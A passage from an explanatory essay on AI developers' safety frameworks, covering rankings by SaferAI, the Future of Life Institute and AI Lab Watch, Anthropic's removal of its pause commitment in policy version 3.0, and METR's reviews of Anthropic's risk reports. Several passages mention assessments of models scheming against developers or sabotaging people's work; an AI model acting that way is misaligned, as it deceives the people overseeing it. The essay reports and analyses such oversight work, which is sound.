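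G42 came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A footnote in the paper discloses that "SaferAI contributed to the process of writing G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework". The disclosure appears twice, with the list of companies and beside G42's score, but includes no details of what SaferAI contributed.

G42 did best where its framework follows established risk management most closely. It scored 90 per cent each for its risk committee and its commitment to annual external audits, and its governance score was second only to Anthropic's. Favouritism is one possible explanation, but an unbiased adviser who believes in these practices would also recommend them to a client and reward them in a ranking. Either way, G42's third place is weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind. Readers can at least check G42's marks against the text, because the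 reasoning behind them is published.

### Other graders

The best-known alternative is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, grade the companies from A to F in six domains. The domains are safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Experts grade the domains they know about and decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The Institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the domains. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

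In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, and the institute explains that their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, so even the safety framework grades cover more than what companies have promised.

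Axios (2026) noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. One of the indicators for information sharing reflects those views by recording whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies on what they did to prevent catastrophe. Risk assessment counted for 27 per cent of the overall score, and preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers counted for 21 per cent. The other categories were safety research, misuse prevention, security, information sharing and planning. There was no separate category for having a good framework. The scorecard seems to have lapsed, since its last update was in September 2025, according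 to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute also reports that SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, so SaferAI's current scores may differ from those in the paper.

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. It has seven criteria and grades from A to F, but they did not use it to grade or rank any companies. Stelling and colleagues preferred 65 narrow criteria because, they argue, a broad term such as "robustness", one of the seven criteria, leaves unclear what a company would have to do to earn a good grade. However, the broad criterion lets a grader mark down a threshold that is clear but far too high.

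Five companies appear in all three rankings.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | AI Lab Watch, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | 3% |

The percentages and grades use different scales, so only the order is comparable. Anthropic is first and xAI last in every column, but Meta and Google DeepMind change places. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead because Meta describes threat scenarios in more detail and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored four times as much as Meta. About 8 of its 21 points came from research (56 per cent in a category worth 14) and another 8 from risk assessment. SaferAI gives no credit for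 either unless the framework commits the company to it. Google DeepMind's research score also helps explain why AI Lab Watch ranked it above OpenAI.

The Institute's grades for frameworks should match SaferAI's most closely, yet they too place Google DeepMind above Meta. The experts read later documents, with evidence up to June 2026, and could weigh them as they liked. These differences could easily reverse SaferAI's one-point gap between the two companies.

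The agreement about first and last place means less than it would if the three assessments were independent, because the Future of Life Institute relies partly on the other two groups' work. It uses SaferAI's four headings and evidence supplied by SaferAI for its frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of companies' research for existential safety.

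## How AI developers responded

SaferAI and METR both assessed G42's framework, which they had also worked on. G42's website describes it as the product of a "collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI disclosed its involvement in its paper. The overlap is also a problem for METR's checklist, in which G42 was one of only six companies with all nine elements.

An acknowledgement like this one, or Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals in 2023, is good evidence that an outside group affected what a company wrote. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because most frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit and the companies may have been responding to governments, to METR's first comparison or to one another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If so, ARC Evals' idea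 reached those companies through a competitor.

### Surveys, press replies and missing frameworks

The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey of 34 questions about matters that public documents rarely cover, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of new models. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the July 2026 index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

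Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in believing this, and a company can fill in a questionnaire without changing what it does. None of the three companies with failing grades replied to the survey. This may have lowered their grades, or they may have had little to report.

Mistral responded to its grade by telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in their own safety controls. It added that it is also risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to some of the Institute's indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. A developer that releases weights can't take them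 back, so it has more reason to say in advance which abilities would stop a release.

Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to do so. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, have no framework either.

### Weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

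Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their commitments. Between its draft of February 2025 and its finished framework of August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" and removed a provision for external testing of safeguards. METR had counted the same revision as progress because the finished framework contained elements that the draft lacked.

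Google DeepMind made its thresholds less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety framework. It also allowed itself to consider the risk from rivals' models when deciding whether to deploy its own. The reasoning is that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could slip across the industry if several companies measure risk this way, because each release makes the next one look less harmful.

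They also caution that a company may change its public text without changing what it does. xAI may have tested its safeguards just as thoroughly after August 2025 as before. Outsiders could judge this more easily if companies published change logs with reasons, as California's SB 53 now requires for material changes.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's largest revision of its policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company explained it at length. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarises an article in TIME.

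Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

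A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because under the old policy doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive exists under any framework of the kind ARC Evals proposed if the company that would have to add the safeguards or pause also interprets the tests.

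Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which its old policy required for more capable models. Anthropic also raised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

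Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving a model at this higher threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them before continuing. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears.

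The policy adds two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and from any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

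### How the reasoning compares with the 2023 clause on rivals

In 2023, ARC Evals accepted that a careful developer might do more harm than good by stopping development while others continued. It treated this case as an exception, and Anthropic at first did the same, in narrower terms. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its exception over time.

| Text | When the developer may go ahead without the safeguards it thinks necessary | What it must do |
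|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' clause, September 2023 | It believes rivals' scaling poses unacceptably high risks and has exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying | Keep working with governments; tell its staff, its board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
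| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | A rival has passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Whenever neither of the two promises to delay applies, though existing protections stay | Publish its assessment of the risk; if it relies on comparison with rivals, also describe its efforts to secure regulation |

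The 2026 policy is looser than ARC Evals' clause in two ways. Anthropic dropped its promise before the dangerous race had begun, and it doesn't have to exhaust other remedies before going ahead. The policy is stricter on disclosure, because Anthropic must tell the public when it thinks its models pose significant risks, which ARC Evals' clause did not require. Campos had argued in 2023 that an exception for rivals would nullify the commitments around it. Anthropic's policy moved closer to such an exception with each major revision.

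Holden Karnofsky, whom ARC Evals had thanked for helping to frame its 2023 proposal, led the work on Anthropic's new policy. He wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The 2023 defences of RSPs had relied heavily on future regulation, since Hubinger expected voluntary policies to lead soon to binding law. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for it.

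### Reactions to the new policy

Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, told TIME the change was a sign that Anthropic saw a need for "triage mode" in its safety planning because techniques for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. His comment suggests a different explanation from Anthropic's. If nobody knows how to make a model safe enough, a promise to wait for adequate safeguards could mean stopping indefinitely, whatever competitors do. ARC Evals had accepted that possibility in 2023.

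Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act, while a report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway would cause much less alarm. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and by 2024 its exception for rivals had made the promise to pause conditional. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then invoked the exception, it would have been tempted to understate how much danger its own model added, and they consider it better to admit the constraint openly.

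This defence holds only if the pause commitment was always weak. Many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

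In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. The finding doesn't show that the others followed Anthropic, since Google DeepMind had taken risk from rivals into account before Anthropic's version 3.0 appeared. The Institute also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several companies and countries, including China, stopping together under terms that each could verify.

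Anthropic did hold models back later that year without waiting for such an agreement. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing it down.

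### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

While companies were weakening their commitments, Anthropic began letting outsiders check some of its evidence. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy.

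METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached the new research threshold. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.6 was well short of that threshold, so the company apparently did not have to commission this review.

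METR saw an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a staff survey. It also had five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from its earlier review.

Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer showed its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

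METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Participants read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the results to rule the higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

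Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up progress dramatically before reaching that point. For instance, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report.

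METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to its report, and published a second version of its review that assumed them. Anthropic would disclose that one survey participant had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR counted the missing answer as a significant issue in its review of the uncorrected report. The corrections make the report more accurate but do not fix the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent.

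Anthropic could have vetoed the May review or redacted parts of it, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic had the same powers over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's August 2026 report, and again redacted nothing. That review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

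METR gained much more access to Anthropic in October. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the first results. METR saw more than it had before, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers must take more on trust than they did in May.

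METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, went further in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the main threshold, which in the July 2026 version of its policy means that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

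### Duties to hire outside auditors

Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

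Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.
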